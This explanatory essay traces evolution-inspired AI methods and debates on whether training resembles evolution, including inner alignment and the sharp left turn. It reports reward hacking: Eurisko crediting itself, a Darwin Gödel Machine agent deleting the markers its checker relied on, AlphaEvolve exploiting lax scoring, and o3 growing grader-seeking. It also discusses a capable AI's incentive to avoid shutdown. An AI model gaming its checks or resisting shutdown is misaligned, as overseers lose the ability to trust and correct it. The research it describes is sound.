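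The evolution anchor contributed little to the error. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except the one for a human-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days barely changes the model's result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. The figure of 10⁴¹ now looks much too high as an estimate of what AI needs, given what systems using far less compute can do. It remains untested as an upper limit and is likely to stay that way.

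## Building AI by selection, from random mutation to informed variation

Turing thought an experimenter could beat evolution partly by choosing which changes to try. The first programmers to evolve software used random changes because these didn't require anyone to know the solution in advance. Researchers have since used more and more knowledge to choose the changes, first through hand-written rules and later through language models. Most recent "evolutionary" systems therefore use informed variation, in which knowledge of the problem guides the changes.

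### Random changes to programs

In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, tried to get a computer to write its own programs. The Harvard Crimson reported the following January that he wanted machines that could translate languages or practise a profession "without being told precisely how". He used an IBM 704 to simulate a small imaginary computer, Herman, whose programs were 64 instructions long. He ran many programs, recorded which instruction occupied each position whenever a program succeeded, and then favoured the instructions with the best records.

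Friedberg described the first results as "limited success". On one of the simplest tasks he could think of, the machine made several hundred thousand errors before it first succeeded. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that the machine took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have.

The procedure relied on good instructions improving results on average, but an instruction's value depends almost entirely on the other 63. Changing one usually breaks the program or makes no difference, so the fitness landscape is mostly flat. The problem gets much worse with harder tasks. If each of two tasks takes 300,000 attempts, and the machine gets no credit until it can do both, learning the pair takes 300,000 × 300,000, or 90 billion, attempts.

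### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University had more success by changing programs according to rules of thumb, or heuristics. His program AM, finished in 1976, explored elementary mathematics. It represented each concept as a short piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of that concept. For instance, replacing "set" with "list" in the code for "a set of sets" gave a new and more general concept. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) describes how AM reached the prime numbers by singling out the numbers that factor only as a pair. It then restricted addition to primes, found that the sums were even numbers, and so arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

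AM then stopped producing good ideas. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, attributed both its success and its failure to how well the code fit the subject. Lisp grew out of mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp definition often produces another meaningful mathematical concept. As AM built new concepts from old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to these longer definitions rarely produced anything useful.

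Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was supposed to solve this by improving its own heuristics. At first the results were terrible, because some heuristics contained more than a page of code. Over six years Lenat broke them into dozens of labelled parts, such as one specifying what to print at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and the same kinds of changes to the code began to produce useful heuristics. This was like redesigning a genome so that more of its mutations were worth trying.

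Eurisko's most famous success was in a 1981 tournament of the war game Traveller, in which players design fleets under more than 100 pages of rules. Each ship had about 50 parameters with perhaps ten values each, far too many combinations to search completely. Eurisko started from a conventional fleet of 20 large ships, changed it at random and simulated battles. It then turned the differences between winners and losers into rules that guided later changes. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won the tournament. Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet, after the organisers changed the rules.

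Lenat tested the value of guided mutation more directly with simulated animals. With random mutation, the animals made almost no progress. They improved quickly when heuristics linked changes that had worked well together, so that one newborn could have thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears. Making several changes at once can cross a fitness valley that would stop natural selection. Lenat gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

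Lenat also did much of the selecting. Every morning he reviewed the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the Traveller victory and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) similarly ask where the meaning of such discoveries "really resides". AM's "numbers", for example, were lists of identical symbols that Lenat recognised as numbers.

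Eurisko did not keep improving itself. *Intelligence Explosion*, an e-book, describes its self-improvement as a process that "runs out of steam and flatlines". Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory, and its changes to its own control code always caused bugs. Haase, who rebuilt much of AM, concluded that discovery stops when a program cannot use its new concepts to form others. For example, AM's rule for producing numbers worked only once because it could not operate on its own output. In 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a decades-long project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

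### Why gradient descent took over

Neural networks avoid one of Friedberg's problems, because a small change to a connection strength usually changes the output only slightly. Selection can therefore improve them, and researchers have evolved small networks for decades. For large networks they use gradient descent instead, because a fitness test returns only a score, while a gradient gives the best direction in which to change all the parameters at once.

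For a network with a billion parameters, computing the gradient takes about three times as much work as running the network once. Finding the gradient by changing one parameter at a time would take a billion runs.

Changing all the parameters at random is quicker than testing them one by one, but most of the movement is wasted. Suppose a random step has length 1 in a space of d dimensions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of its d components add up to 1, so the average square is 1/d, and a typical component is about

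1/√d.

When a model has n parameters, a random step's component along any given direction, including the direction of fastest improvement, is typically about 1/√n of the step's length. If a search tests a random step and its opposite and keeps the better one, it makes about a tenth as much progress as a gradient step of the same length with 100 parameters, and about 1/31,600 as much with a billion.

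If a search averages N random steps, weighted by their scores, the fraction of the resulting step that lies along the gradient rises to about √(N/d), where d is the number of parameters and N is much smaller than d. With a billion parameters, a population of 10,000 raises the fraction from 1/31,600 to about 1/316. To come close to the gradient's direction, the population would have to be about as large as the number of parameters.

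Selection does not need a smooth score, so it remains useful when the score comes from running a program, playing a game or asking a person. Reinforcement learning can also use such scores. A language model, for example, writes several answers at random. The computer can calculate how each parameter affects the probability of each answer, so gradient descent can make the higher-scoring answers more likely.

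### Small populations and large language models

The dimension argument seemed to rule out selection on the parameters of a large language model. In 2025 a team at Cognizant AI Lab and MIT tried it anyway. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used an evolution strategy, a method that dates from the 1960s and 1970s, to fine-tune models with up to eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Each round of the method has four steps:

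1. Make 30 variants of the model by adding a small random number to every parameter.
2. Let each variant answer the same problems and score its answers.
3. Rescale the scores so that their average is zero.
4. Multiply each variant's random changes by its rescaled score, average the results, and move the original model slightly in that direction.

Step 4 differs from ordinary selection because no variant survives whole. All 30 contribute, and those with below-average scores move the model away from their own changes. As in MacKay's model of sexual reproduction, each score gives a little information about every site.

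The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The next table compares the evolution strategy with the best of three versions of reinforcement learning for each model.

| Model and parameters | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
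| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues used the same evolution strategy settings for every model but tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each one. Earlier evolution strategies had used populations of 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) credits their work with overturning a long-held assumption that such methods need populations in the thousands. However, one arithmetic puzzle is a narrow basis for claiming that evolution beats reinforcement learning in general.

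The dimension argument is correct, and experiments support it. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) finds that for every unit a model moves in a useful direction during fine-tuning, it moves 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. The formula √(N/d) gives about the same ratio for 30 variants and seven billion parameters. But the argument doesn't account for the fact that the irrelevant movement does very little harm.

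The wasted movement can do little harm because it is spread over billions of directions. In the example with seven billion parameters, 15,000 units of movement come to only about 0.18 units along any one direction. If the model's performance depended on only 1,000 of those directions, a number chosen for illustration, the harmful movement would total about six units. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* states the condition in terms of curvature, or how sharply performance falls as the model moves off course. As long as the random part of the update is small enough that curvature reduces performance only slightly, the model gets nearly the full benefit of the useful part.

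Some of the apparent need for larger populations came from the rescaling in step 3. With two variants, rescaling always turns the scores into +1 and −1, whether the variants differ by one answer or by 100, so luck on a single question can cause a full-sized update. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training with two variants and right-or-wrong scoring collapsed with rescaling and recovered without it. A very small population can still fail, because when two variants get the same score, there is no way to tell from it which is better.

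Other researchers are less optimistic. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the direct method ineffective and unstable for large models, since its random changes are almost at right angles to the best direction and can carry the model far from where it started. It proposes searching a much smaller space built from directions that gradient descent has already found useful, which makes the variation informed. In a 2026 paper cited in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), Immanuel Abdi and colleagues argue that evolution strategies make language models forget earlier skills. That would not be surprising, because changes that are harmless for arithmetic puzzles may damage other skills, and the score does not measure that damage.

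These results also depend on what the model learned beforehand. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that training a language model from scratch, unlike fine-tuning one, requires large populations. Thirty random variants are enough only when the search starts from a model that gradient descent has already trained on human writing.

### Mutations written by a language model

Language models can also supply the mutations. Joel Lehman and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested this in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), using models trained on edits that programmers had saved with short messages explaining each change. Given a program and a message such as "Fixed bugs", the model proposes a change that a programmer might make.

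The team compared the language model's changes with random mutation on a program that computes the parity of four inputs, the kind of function on which selection makes no progress in Valiant's theory. They put up to five bugs into a correct version and measured how often a single mutation fixed them all. The success rate of random mutation fell roughly exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five bugs it produced no correct programs. The language model's success rate fell only about linearly after the second bug.

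We would expect the exponential fall if each repair is a separate accident. If a random change has one chance in 1,000 of making any particular repair, it has one in a million of making two and one in 10¹⁵ of making five. A programmer who sees what the code is meant to do can fix all five together, and the model imitates such programmers.

Parity is a textbook function, so the model may have restored a program that appeared many times in its training data. Lehman and colleagues' main experiment is harder to explain that way, because they evolved Python programs for a task that was not in the training data, building two-dimensional walking robots out of weights and springs. The search started from simple hand-written programs, kept the best robot for each combination of height, width and mass, and produced hundreds of thousands of working programs. The model had therefore learned something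 general about how to change programs, beyond memorizing finished ones.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023, used the same combination on open problems in mathematics. A language model rewrote one short function, and a checker scored the result. In the cap set problem, each coordinate of a grid has three possible values, and the aim is to choose as many points as possible with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points; the largest previously known had 496. Such results took millions of samples from the model.

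AlphaEvolve, which the same company announced in May 2025, can change whole programs in any language. It works in a cycle:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate and returns its scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of earlier programs. It puts the parent into a prompt with other successful programs, their scores and any notes about the problem.
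3. A language model replies with edits to the parent. A fast model writes many of them, and a slower, stronger one adds occasional better ideas.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, with easy tests first so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
5. The database keeps promising programs, including unusual ones as well as those with the highest scores, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers. The usual method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The saving compounds in large matrices because the method can treat blocks of a matrix like single numbers. Other researchers soon found ways to use 48 multiplications without complex numbers.

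AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. According to Google, a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve wrote recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and another of its programs cut the training time of the Gemini models by 1%. These are small percentages of very large costs, and nobody outside Google can check the figures.

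The developers also tested what each component contributed by removing it, using matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. One version had no evolution, so it gave the model the original program every time. Another used only the small language model, and a third left background information out of the prompts. A fourth could change only part of the program, and a fifth could not improve its own instructions to the model. All five did worse than the full system, which suggests that both selection and the model's knowledge contributed to its performance.

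Better variation also reduced the number of trials. FunSearch needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve typically needed thousands. In September 2025, Sakana AI reported that its system ShinkaEvolve had beaten the best known result on a circle-packing problem after only 150 samples. Natural selection could do very little with 150 mutations. The problems differ, so these numbers do not measure the improvement exactly.

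### Agents that rewrite their own code

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves programs that its users want, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced it in May 2025 and named it after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of proving that they will help.

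The system starts with one coding agent, a language model combined with software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The language model never changes. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent gets an analysis of tasks it failed and creates a new agent by changing its own software in response. The new agent takes a set of programming tests and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

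After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included better editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing among them. The improved software also helped when the team switched to a different language model, so the gains were not specific to the original one.

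Zhang and colleagues ran a version without the archive that always built on the latest agent. It improved much less, because one bad change affected every later agent. With the archive, the best agent's line of descent included agents that had scored worse than their parents. Natural selection would tend to eliminate such agents, but an archive can keep them available indefinitely, so the search can cross fitness valleys. A version in which the original agent made all the changes also did worse than the full system, so the agents had evidently become better at making improvements as well as at solving tasks.

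One run took about two weeks and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and it improved the software around a language model that someone else had trained. Researchers have since applied the idea to agents that do research. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) cite AIDE², an AI research agent that repeatedly modifies its own code and tests the results (Srikanth et al., 2026). They also see evolution in the work of the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. Those agents shared partial results as they worked, so each could build on what others had learned, which organisms cannot do through their genes.

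### Search without a fixed goal

All these systems search for something a person has specified. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that this is a mistake when the goal is ambitious, because the steps that lead to a great discovery seldom resemble the discovery itself. Vacuum tubes led to computers, for example, but nobody trying to build a computer in 1850 would have started with vacuum tubes.

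In their 2011 paper *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley compared two searches using simulated robots in mazes. One search rewarded robots for ending close to the exit. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and rewarded robots for ending far from where earlier robots had ended. The mazes were deceptive because the most direct way towards the exit led into dead ends, which were local peaks for the first search. That search solved the harder maze in three of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39.

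A maze has a limited number of places to end up, so a search for new places will eventually reach the exit. A larger space has endless new behaviors that serve no purpose. The experimenters also guided the search by measuring novelty as a robot's final position instead of, for example, the number of times it turned left. Later work, some of it from Clune's group, uses a language model to identify which new tasks would be interesting, so knowledge of human interests directs the search.

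Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed applying open-ended search to general intelligence. He thought most researchers were trying to invent the parts of a mind separately, and he listed dozens of candidates, such as memory, attention and curiosity. Someone would then have to combine them, although parts often interfere with each other. His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn how to make a general AI. It would have to discover the network's structure, its learning method, and the environments in which it learns. Clune considered the environments the hardest of these because people had barely begun to work on them.

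His first main argument was that learned solutions tend to replace hand-made ones. Programmers once wrote the rules for recognising objects in pictures, then wrote only the features for a program to use, and from about 2012 let networks learn everything. His second was that an AI-generating algorithm is "the only approach that we are certain can work", since evolution produced human minds. This argument is weakened by the same selection effect as Moravec's and Chalmers's, because we would observe a success however unlikely it was.

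The main objection is the amount of computation required. Clune acknowledged that evolution used "unfathomable" amounts of it and hoped researchers could find shortcuts that keep what made evolution work. But testing a learning method requires training a model with it. If each test took as much computation as training Grok 4, the largest published figure for any model, testing 1,000 methods would take about 5 × 10²⁹ operations. Researchers can test methods on small models instead, but those that work there may fail on large ones.

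The general models of 2026 support Clune's first argument better than his proposal. They learned most of their abilities from data, and their developers did not assemble dozens of separate faculties by hand. But people chose the networks and learning methods and trained the models by gradient descent. Human writing provided much of the variety that Clune wanted an algorithm to generate.

### What people still supply

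The most important thing people supply is the evaluator. Lenat thought automated discovery worked only in subjects where a program could carry out or simulate its own experiments. AlphaEvolve's successes fit this view, since they come from mathematics and computing, where a program can measure the result. Lenat added that a simulator limits what the program can find, so a program using a simulator based on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but could not discover Einstein's.

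An evaluator must also reward what people actually want. One of Eurisko's first new heuristics quickly reached almost the highest possible value, and Lenat could not see why. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat had to put part of the code where Eurisko could not change it. In Traveller, Eurisko found that a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so it designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left enough crew after a hit.

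More capable systems have the same problem. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking code relied on. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, found that it often exploited weaknesses in their scoring programs, such as a tolerance for small errors, so they had to write stricter programs. More search does not correct a flawed score, and Lo and Zhao show in a mathematical model that it can lead to the wrong result faster.

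Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposes removing the evaluator and having simulated units compete for energy in an artificial world, with no score to exploit. But Zare admits that somebody still has to write the rules by which units gain energy. Units can survive by those rules without doing anything useful or intelligent. Eurisko's crew of 101 exploited the rules of a simulated world, not a score. The proposal has no experimental results that address this problem.

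People also supply AlphaEvolve's starting program, the form it is written in and, through the language model, most of the knowledge behind each change. Deutsch suspects that the knowledge in an evolved robot comes largely from its programmer, and his suspicion therefore applies even more strongly to AlphaEvolve.

The tests without evolution and without the archive show that keeping many candidates, testing them and building on the survivors improves on what a language model can do alone. But random mutation did badly on Friedberg's programs, Lenat's animals and Lehman's bugs, and its one large-scale success, in fine-tuning, starts from a model that has already learned from human writing. An engineer who copies evolution therefore has good reason to copy the selection and the archive, and to replace the random mutations with the best available knowledge of the problem.

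## Whether training an AI resembles evolution, and what follows for its goals

A program's capability does not determine what it will try to do in situations its makers never tested. The best-known precedent is natural selection, which favoured traits that led to more offspring but produced people who use contraception. If training an AI is like evolution, a company that trains a model to be helpful might get one that pursues a different goal. Writers on AI disagree about which part of evolution corresponds to which part of training, and the answer affects how much of this warning applies to AI.

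### Two goals that look the same in training

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the standard version of the warning that training may produce an AI with its own objective. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that reduce the error. The network it produces may also be an optimizer, with its own objective, if planning ahead helps with the training task.

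Programmers specify the reward, but nobody writes down the goal that the agent learns. Suppose they reward an agent for reaching the door in each of many mazes, and every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave identically in these mazes and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't steer gradient descent toward either goal. Which goal emerges depends on which is easier for the network to learn. In a new maze with a blue door and some other red object, an agent that seeks red things will navigate competently to the red object instead of the door.

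Researchers have seen this happen in a video game. They rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite this example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

Hubinger and colleagues use *outer alignment* to mean making the reward match what the programmers want, and *inner alignment* to mean making the system's own goal match the reward. Human evolution is their example of failed inner alignment. People make plans, but hardly anyone plans to make their gene variants more common, and some decide to have no children. In a footnote, they call this comparison "an evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny, but the argument about red doors does not depend on it.

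### Ice cream, honesty and tame animals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on evolution much more heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one passage, retold in *And it was surprisingly good*, they imagine aliens who study human evolution and try to predict what people will like to eat. The aliens could work out that people would crave fat, sugar and salt, but they would not predict ice cream, because bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits those cravings at least as well. People also invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy.

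Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even engineers who know exactly how they trained an AI could not predict what it would pursue once it had options it didn't have in training. They expect it to have a tangle of strange drives, and they think a powerful AI that acted on those drives would be fatal to people.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote it, argues that AI training differs from evolution because a language model can already have the relevant concepts when developers try to give it goals. Selection could not have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. But a language model learns what honesty and helpfulness mean from human writing before its developers start to shape its behaviour, so later training can draw on those concepts.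 Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand honesty without having it as a goal.

He also thinks strange motives would matter less in an AI that follows instructions, because it needs only to reject dangerous actions in the situations it actually meets. An AI that pursued its own long-term plans for the world would need almost exactly the right values. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes that no person would make, yet many are reliable enough to use. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this with systems smarter than people.

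In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested animal breeding as a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers choose what to reward and can change it when they dislike the results. He thought that people bred for friendliness would probably be friendly, at least within the present range of human behaviour. The guppy experiments support part of this, because the breeders got the larger brains they selected for, but the fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, which the breeders had not selected for.

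### Is training more like evolution or childhood?

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) compares training an AI to the learning a person does within a lifetime. In this analogy, engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the genome, and the trained model corresponds to an adult's way of thinking.

Byrnes doubts that anyone will get general intelligence from an automated search that invents its own learning algorithm while the programmers have no idea how that algorithm works. Engineers designed aircraft by studying birds and aerodynamics, not by running an evolutionary search over body plans, and people also designed every well-known learning algorithm. He argues that automated search is best for programs that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A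 learning algorithm rests on a few simple principles, so people can design it themselves. One run may also take weeks on a supercomputer, so it is rarely practical for a search to test it.

Language models fit this scheme imperfectly. They can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, and that ability came from gradient descent, not from an engineer's design. Byrnes conceded something similar about GPT-3 in an update, but did not think this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence. He expects very difficult problems with an AI's goals whether training resembles evolution or childhood, and does not claim that his comparison makes AI safe.

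In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, a "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has built most of what it needs, and pretraining gives a model a similar head start. But Karpathy says that companies are making ghosts and not animals, because the model gets its head start by imitating what people wrote.

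Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. He told Patel in 2025 that a language model has no real goal, because predicting the next word does not change the world. Animals learn by acting and finding out what happens. In his view, researchers who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

| Comparison | What corresponds to evolution | What corresponds to learning within a life |
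|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Training | The trained model's own search for good plans |
| Byrnes | Engineers' work on the learning code | Training |
| Karpathy | Pretraining on human writing | Later training on tasks |

Companies in 2026 pretrain their models on text and then apply reinforcement learning, so different comparisons fit different stages. A pretrained model can imitate the motives of the many people who wrote its training text. Reinforcement learning then changes its behaviour according to a score, and most of the evidence of misdirected goals concerns this stage.

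### What a genome cannot specify

Evolution can pass on only rules for growth and learning, because the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it sets every connection strength directly, and copying a model copies all of those strengths. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds about 2,600 times as much data as a human genome.

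The bottleneck limits which goals evolution could build in. A sweetness detector on the tongue, connected to the brain's reward system, takes relatively few genetic instructions. A desire for something the brain must first learn about, such as relatives' reproductive success, is much harder to specify because each brain forms and stores that concept through its own experience. People therefore inherit fairly crude drives and learn their other goals.

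Gradient descent can change the connections that hold a learned concept, which supports Carlsmith's point about honesty. This access does not give developers control over the goal, because they usually do not know which connections hold which concept, and gradient descent changes whatever reduces the error. If every door in training is red, a model that confuses doors with red things makes no error to correct. Evolution's bottleneck is one explanation of why people do not want genetic fitness, and although it does not apply to gradient descent, a model can still learn the wrong goal from rewards that fit several goals equally well.

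### Why human ability took off

Evolution also features in a dispute about timing. In 2022 Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities quickly extend to fields far from its training, such as bioengineering, while its good behaviour fails to extend with them. His argument from human history has four steps:

1. Selection gave apes hunger and sexual desire, which led them to spread their genes although they could not understand why that mattered.
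2. Their descendants became able to reason about almost anything. They soon outdid every other animal in speed through the air, altitude and the weight they could carry, though selection had never favoured skill at building rockets.
3. They could now have eaten and mated for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms instead.
4. General ability therefore carried over to new situations, and the match between behaviour and genetic fitness did not.

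Soares argues that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than it corrects unintended goals. False beliefs lead to failed predictions in every field, so many kinds of training teach the same habits of accurate thought. No similar correction steers a mind towards the goal its makers intended, because accurate thinking is useful for any goal. He adds that a capable system has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal, so training it to accept shutdown may stop working as it becomes more capable.

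Some writers deny that people have diverged from evolution's "goal". Jacob Cannell points out that there are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. But selection acts mainly on competing gene variants within a species, and a large population may result more from cheap food than from anyone's wish to spread their genes. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the dispute, Byrnes notes that most countries now have fewer than the 2.1 births per woman that keep a population stable. He adds that if people explicitly wanted genetic fitness, they would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

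Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, offers a different explanation of the human leap. He argues that in most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only the small genetic change produced by selection remains. Human culture began to preserve some of that learning. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one per generation. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge still grows about 100,000 times faster than it could through genes.

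This calculation counts updates rather than the information gained from them. If selection gained 600 bits per generation, the figure from Hledík and colleagues' bound, and each brain update gained one bit, culture would be about 200 times as fast. The result depends heavily on guesses, but culture is much faster in both versions.

Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to remove. Companies put most of their computing into one large run, rather than training a model for a billion steps, deleting it, making one small change to the design and starting again. They also train new models from scratch, but each uses so much more computing than the last that saving the earlier work would not produce a similar leap. He concludes that if we know what caused the human leap, and AI development lacks that cause, evolution provides no evidence about sudden gains in AI.

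He makes a similar argument about goals. Each person's brain learns from its own experiences, so people today are not Stone Age brains trained in one environment and then moved to another. A person who has never tasted ice cream, for example, does not crave it. On this view, modern tastes come from training a new brain on new experiences, and are not an example of a system changing its goals after training.

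### Answers to Pope

In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit disputes the claim that other animals lose what they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that evolution took so long to exploit it. Kulveit thinks humans' leap in ability may have had another cause, such as the start of cultural evolution as a second search running on many brains at once. He also imagines a spell, only 128 bits long, that gives great power to the first ape to recite it. A discovery like that would bring sudden gains even if each generation passed on no more information than before.

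This weakens Pope's claim to know the cause, but it does not show that the other channels carried much information. A beaver can inherit a dam, but it could not learn a procedure as long as the manioc recipe from one. A small improvement in copying may also matter enormously once a population can keep most of what it discovers.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends the use of evolution as evidence about AI by imagining a history in which civilisation took millions of years of steady progress and people consciously tried to spread their genes. He argues that anyone would count that history as a reason to worry less about AI, so the actual history must be some reason to worry more. The logic is sound, but it does not determine how much more to worry, and one case with a disputed cause should not count for much.

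Mowshowitz also thinks that Pope's argument still allows for a sudden leap like the human one. Pope accepts that progress could become very fast in two ways, if AI systems contribute to AI research or if they gather their own training data. Both resemble culture, since one generation's results help to train the next. Pope expects a smaller jump than the human one because neither would suddenly start a process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Mowshowitz doubts this because many copies of a human-level AI might do research at a computer's speed.

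Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope leaves out half of what makes culture powerful. Besides passing ideas on, people discard bad ones and keep building on the rest. In early 2025 Byrnes thought AI systems did very little of this discarding and building by themselves, except in fields where results can be checked perfectly, such as formal mathematics. The agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem have since done it on a large scale in such a field. A system that could do it in any field would keep creating situations that its training never covered.

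Byrnes illustrates the same worry without the evolutionary comparison by imagining a designer, Ev, who built people 100,000 years ago. She wanted them to have many descendants, so she made them like sweet food, dislike pain and take an interest in new places. She tested the design in Africa, where it worked, and then left. When she returned, she found ice cream, video games and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she had given them. Although Ev had designed every drive deliberately, the result surprised her because people had changed their surroundings.

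Ev went 100,000 years without checking what was happening, whereas AI developers can check far more often. Byrnes accepts that this difference matters a great deal. But he doubts that frequent checks will be enough for a system that runs a company or a research programme, since such a system is useful largely because it does things its supervisors did not foresee.

The dispute combines a claim about sudden growth in ability with a claim about goals, and either could be true without the other. Even if Pope is right that human ability grew suddenly for reasons that do not apply to AI, people's goals still differ from genetic fitness. If an AI's abilities grow gradually, developers have more chances to notice a misdirected goal, but gradual growth does not correct the goal by itself.

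### Experiments on trained models

Researchers can now study misdirected goals directly in the AI systems they are worried about. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever it believes its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray note suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4 after reasoning about the grader.

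Models do not always state such reasoning, and they may distrust a note in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed:

1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks, which implied that graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python while the company's leaders prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks.
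4. They measured how often each copy used the first style, and subtracted.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which beliefs about the grader cause a model's behaviour to change. If the copy of a model that believes graders like a style uses it 80% of the time, and the other copy uses it 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignores both the graders and the company's leaders has a gap of zero, and one that follows the leaders has a negative gap.

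The team applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the company, stayed small. The grader's influence on honesty also grew. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required. A late version's decision to keep the promise depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded than an early version's did.

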